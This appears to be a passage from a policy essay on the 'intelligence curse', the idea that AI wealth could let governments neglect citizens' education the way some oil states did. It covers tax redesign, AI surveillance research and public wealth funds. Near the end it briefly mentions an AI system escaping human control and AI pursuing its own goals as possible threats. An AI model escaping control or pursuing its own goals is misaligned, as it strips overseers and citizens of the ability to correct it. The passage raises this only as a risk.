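Andersen and Ross found that oil harmed democracy only after governments took control of the industry. If AI followed the same pattern, public ownership of AI companies, which many people propose as a remedy, could put the government in the position of an oil-rich ruler.

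The comparison with Oman or Equatorial Guinea hardly applies to countries without AI companies, because they would have no windfall to share or steal. Their workers could lose jobs to systems owned abroad, and their governments would lose wage taxes without gaining any rent. Irwin and colleagues add that multinational technology companies already record profits in low-tax countries, which makes those profits harder to tax even in the countries where customers spend the money.

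### How the tax base would shift

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, worked out what happens to taxes on wages as capital takes a larger share of output. In their model, the most that a government can raise from wages, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of output that goes to owners of capital, so 1 − α goes to workers. The term ε measures how much people cut back their work when their after-tax pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the formula gives these ceilings.

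| Workers' share of output | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 75% | 50% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

Taxes of all kinds now raise about 25% of output in the United States. If workers' share of output fell to 30%, wage taxes alone would have to exceed 80% to raise the same amount. If it fell to 10%, even a 100% tax on wages would not raise enough.

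The table shows shares, not amounts. If the economy grew tenfold while workers' share of income fell from 67% to 10%, total wages would still rise by about half. A smaller labour share therefore does not prove that wage taxes will bring in less money or that schooling will stop yielding a financial return.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend that governments move to taxing consumption while people still do most of the buying. Raising all current US revenue this way would require a tax of about 37.5% of the pre-tax price. A consumption tax would reach income from any source once people spent it, and would discourage investment less than a tax on machines.

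A consumption tax can keep the government funded without giving it a reason to teach anyone. Suppose a government pays a redundant worker 1,000, and she spends it all on goods taxed at 37.5%. The treasury gets back about 273 whether or not she can read, because schooling does not increase her state payment the way it increased her wages.

At a later stage, AI systems might produce most of the value while their owners reinvest nearly all of it. Taxes on wages and purchases would then miss most of the economy, so Korinek and Lockwood turn to taxing AI capital. They compare this to harvesting a tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4%. With other plausible assumptions, it is about 11%. The tax funds all human consumption in this model, so people would depend on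 the state more than any Gulf citizen has.

The calculation assumes that a government wants to maximise its people's welfare, but Drago and Laine ask why it still would. *AI and the Economy* (2026) does not answer this question either. It describes a virtuous cycle in which AI increases output and tax revenue, governments spend more on public goods such as education, and those goods raise productivity again. More revenue would let a government spend more on education, but Equatorial Guinea had the revenue and still neglected its schools. The last step also fails if educated people no longer add to production.

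### If AI makes teaching cheaper

Unlike oil, AI might lower the cost of schooling as well as its value. The earlier illustrative calculation, in which a year of school cost 1,000 and raised earnings by 250 a year, shows how these two effects can offset each other.

| | Cost of a year of school | Present value of extra earnings | Tax rate at which the treasury breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 3,843 | 26% |
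| AI halves the cost | 500 | 3,843 | 13% |
| AI halves the cost and the wage gain | 500 | 1,922 | 26% |
| AI halves the cost and removes nine-tenths of the wage gain | 500 | 384 | None |

In the last row, schooling costs more than the pupil gains from it, so even a 100% tax on that gain would not repay the treasury. The cost would have to fall to 100 for the break-even rate to return to 26%.

Governments may also misjudge what to teach. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) models an AI that makes a skill easier to teach while lowering the wage it earns. A planner who notices only the easier teaching gives the skill more lesson time, while one who also accounts for the lower wage gives it less, and the gap between them widens as AI improves. The first planner also neglects non-cognitive skills. School budgets could therefore hold up for years after some lessons had stopped raising students'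 earnings, so a fall in spending would be a late sign of any intelligence curse.

Cheap teaching makes it easier for a state to school its citizens for any reason, including to make them obedient. Niyazov needed thousands of teachers to spread his book, and some of them privately mocked his reforms. A ruler who controlled an AI tutor could spread the same lessons without relying on teachers who might privately doubt them.

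### Would rulers still fear their people?

Eibl and Hertog find that organised threats make oil-rich rulers more generous, which offers some hope for people without economic power. Drago and Laine give three objections to relying on this finding.

Drago and Laine argue that fear only counteracts a government's incentive to neglect people, without removing it. This is true, but it is also true of elections, which they want to strengthen. Fear of losing office can still lead a government to provide schools.

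Their second objection is that rulers may return to repression once a threat has passed. Oman's record is more encouraging, since most of its school expansion came after the rebels had gone. But Oman also had many foreign-held jobs that educated citizens could take over, and a country with AI might not have such jobs.

The most serious objection is that AI could make revolt hopeless. States might detect nearly every conspiracy early and defeat any uprising with cheap autonomous drones. There is already evidence on early detection. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial-recognition AI in Chinese prefectures, using records of protests and of purchases by police and other security agencies. In the quarter after unrest, these agencies bought more facial-recognition AI, and they also bought more high-resolution cameras.

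Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether the purchases worked, because unrest itself led to purchases, which would distort a simple comparison of places with more and less AI. Some weather makes protests more likely, and the researchers checked whether it led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in past AI purchases cut the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. The same increase in both AI and cameras cut it by about half, while cameras alone had no clear effect. AI bought by other government departments made no significant difference, so the result probably does not reflect better local government in general.

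The estimate of a quarter is statistically fragile, since in some versions of the analysis it narrowly misses the usual 5% significance level. Scattered local protests also differ from a mass movement that aims to take over the state. But the study covers AI from the 2010s, and later systems can do much more than match faces.

Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. This matters because people who enforce a ruler's orders can refuse them, as some of the French National Guard did in the early 1830s. A ruler with automated forces would have less reason to worry about the loyalty of thousands of armed men, or to educate them.

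*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states rule by threatening people and appealing to their honour or loyalty, and neither method works on an autonomous machine. Workers made redundant would also add to the number of disaffected citizens. The prediction depends heavily on AI being hard for rulers to control. If they can control it, the added discontent may not endanger them.

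Even a ruler who controls his machines must fear the few people who could take them from him. This fear would be more like Obiang's fear of a coup than Qaboos's fear of a popular movement, and it would give the ruler little reason to build schools.

### AI in place of newspapers

Dictators in Egorov, Guriev and Sonin's model need newspapers to monitor officials, whereas facial recognition is used to monitor citizens. AI could monitor officials in other ways, for example by comparing payrolls with attendance records or checking satellite images to see whether a contractor built a road. Only the ruler would see the results, and a corrupt official could not bribe the AI as he might bribe a secret policeman.

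In the earlier example, a ruler with no other source of information tolerated newspapers if holding office was worth less than 150 to him. Newspapers brought him gains of 15. If AI monitoring supplied 14 of that, the threshold would fall to 10.

An AI monitor depends on the data it receives. Officials could deceive it much as Beijing hospitals deceived international inspectors during the SARS outbreak, whereas journalists can talk to patients' families. AI may therefore replace newspapers for tracking things that sensors and bank records capture, but do worse where learning the truth depends on what people are willing to tell someone they trust. If AI replaced the officials, the ruler would have fewer people to monitor, but he would need a way to tell whether the AI was serving him.

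### Doubts about the curse itself

Some critics reject the comparison between oil and AI because they doubt the resource curse. Countries such as Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show what oil did. In *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, Frankel (2026) argues that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the idea that oil and gas production must crowd out manufacturing. Drago and Laine could accept this because it is a separate claim from the one about schools. The rise in schooling in many new oil states is better evidence against a general curse.

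Drago and Laine's side of the debate has cited Karl, who argued that the source of a state's revenue shapes its institutions. But Karl also stressed that institutions built before oil revenue arrived can change the result, which makes this work weaker support for the claim that the resource curse occurs everywhere.

Other critics accept that the incentive exists but think it will act too slowly to be the main danger. In their view, an AI-assisted coup, mass propaganda or an AI system that escapes human control could end popular government long before school budgets shrink. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that the leaders of states and top AI companies could lose power unless AI pursued its own goals. But it accepts that states will lose some incentive to put citizens' interests first, and that power could pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials.

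Democracies spend heavily on pensions and health care for retired people, who do little paid work, partly because retired people vote. This gives some hope that states would also support citizens whose work they no longer need. But workers also have an interest in keeping pensions, because they expect to retire one day. If nobody worked, the owners of AI would have no similar reason to expect to need the same support.

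Generosity might also cost very little. If a country spent 5% of its income on education and its economy grew tenfold, the same schools would cost only 0.5% of its income. A government with even slight goodwill could afford them. But a low cost helps only if the government still has some motive to pay it. Oman expanded its schools rapidly on about 2% of government spending, while Equatorial Guinea spent a similar share and neglected its schools.

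### Taxes, funds and ownership

Most proposals to prevent an intelligence curse try to secure a share of AI income for the public before companies become too powerful to tax. Only some would also give the government a reason to invest in people.

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax. Tokens are the small units of text that language models process, and companies often charge by the token. A 10% tax would raise 10 cents on a customer's $1 bill. The tax would apply where people use the AI, so countries without AI companies would collect it too. Business customers would be exempt, to avoid taxing investment. Cloud computing companies would check the token counts, because an AI company could misreport them. A flat charge per token would tax some languages more heavily, because the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another.

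Korinek and Lockwood support taxes of this kind on final customers, but would mostly avoid taxing computing hardware and robots until AI systems dominate the economy. They also favour taxing rents, such as profits from market power, because this need not reduce investment. This is partly why Norway can tax oil profits heavily. With AI, it is harder to tell a rent from a fair return on a risky investment.

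Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe how these ideas have entered American politics. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund for workers and infrastructure with contributions from technology companies. OpenAI has revived its chief executive Sam Altman's plan to distribute gains from AI capital to the public. Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax tied to data centres' electricity use, apparently the first in the country.

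An electricity tax is easy to measure, like a per-barrel oil royalty, but a company can build its next data centre in another state. A fund that owns shares in the company partly avoids this problem because it gains from the company's profits wherever they are earned. Whether the fund protects schools depends on who decides how to spend its money. Alaska's experience suggests that a yearly cash dividend can compete with schools for state money.

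Korinek and Lockwood also discuss Universal Basic Capital, which would give people direct ownership of AI companies. This would have an advantage over state ownership if citizens paid tax on their profits, because Martínez's Colombian results suggest that people may watch tax money more carefully than royalties. It would not restore the treasury's return on schooling, because dividends do not depend on the shareholder's education.

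A more elaborate plan would reward companies for keeping people productive. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a levy on the value that machines add. The rate would rise when a company replaced workers and fall when it trained them or created new kinds of jobs. Part of the money would fund payroll tax cuts, and part would go into a public fund for education and dividends. The levy depends on working out how much of a product's value came from machines rather than workers, which would be difficult to measure and easy to dispute.

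If governments stop answering to their citizens, money is only part of the problem. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought proposed giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems, so that no one branch could overpower the rest. She also favoured AI tools that help people make sense of the world. Such tools would be an information investment that does not depend on anyone's wages.

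Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that governments have redesigned taxes after earlier economic changes, though sometimes late, for example by introducing modern income taxes in the early 20th century. Governments made those reforms while they still needed workers and, often, soldiers. If Drago and Laine are right, a late response to AI would be more dangerous, because people would have less power to demand reform.

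### Where things stand at the end of 2026

Mass redundancy is still a forecast. HRD America reported in December 2026 that US unemployment was 4.0% in November, although payrolls fell by 6,000 that month. Young workers may be affected first. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues as finding that unemployment rose 16% in early-career jobs exposed to AI and did not change for experienced workers. But the study measured a relative fall in employment, which need not raise unemployment, because a young person who does not get one job may take another or stay in education.

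No government is known to have cut its education budget because AI had made its people's work less valuable. Saudi Arabia's cut for 2027 came amid a war and higher military spending, and Alaska's disputes are about oil money and dividends. No government has yet replaced its wage taxes with taxes on AI, either.
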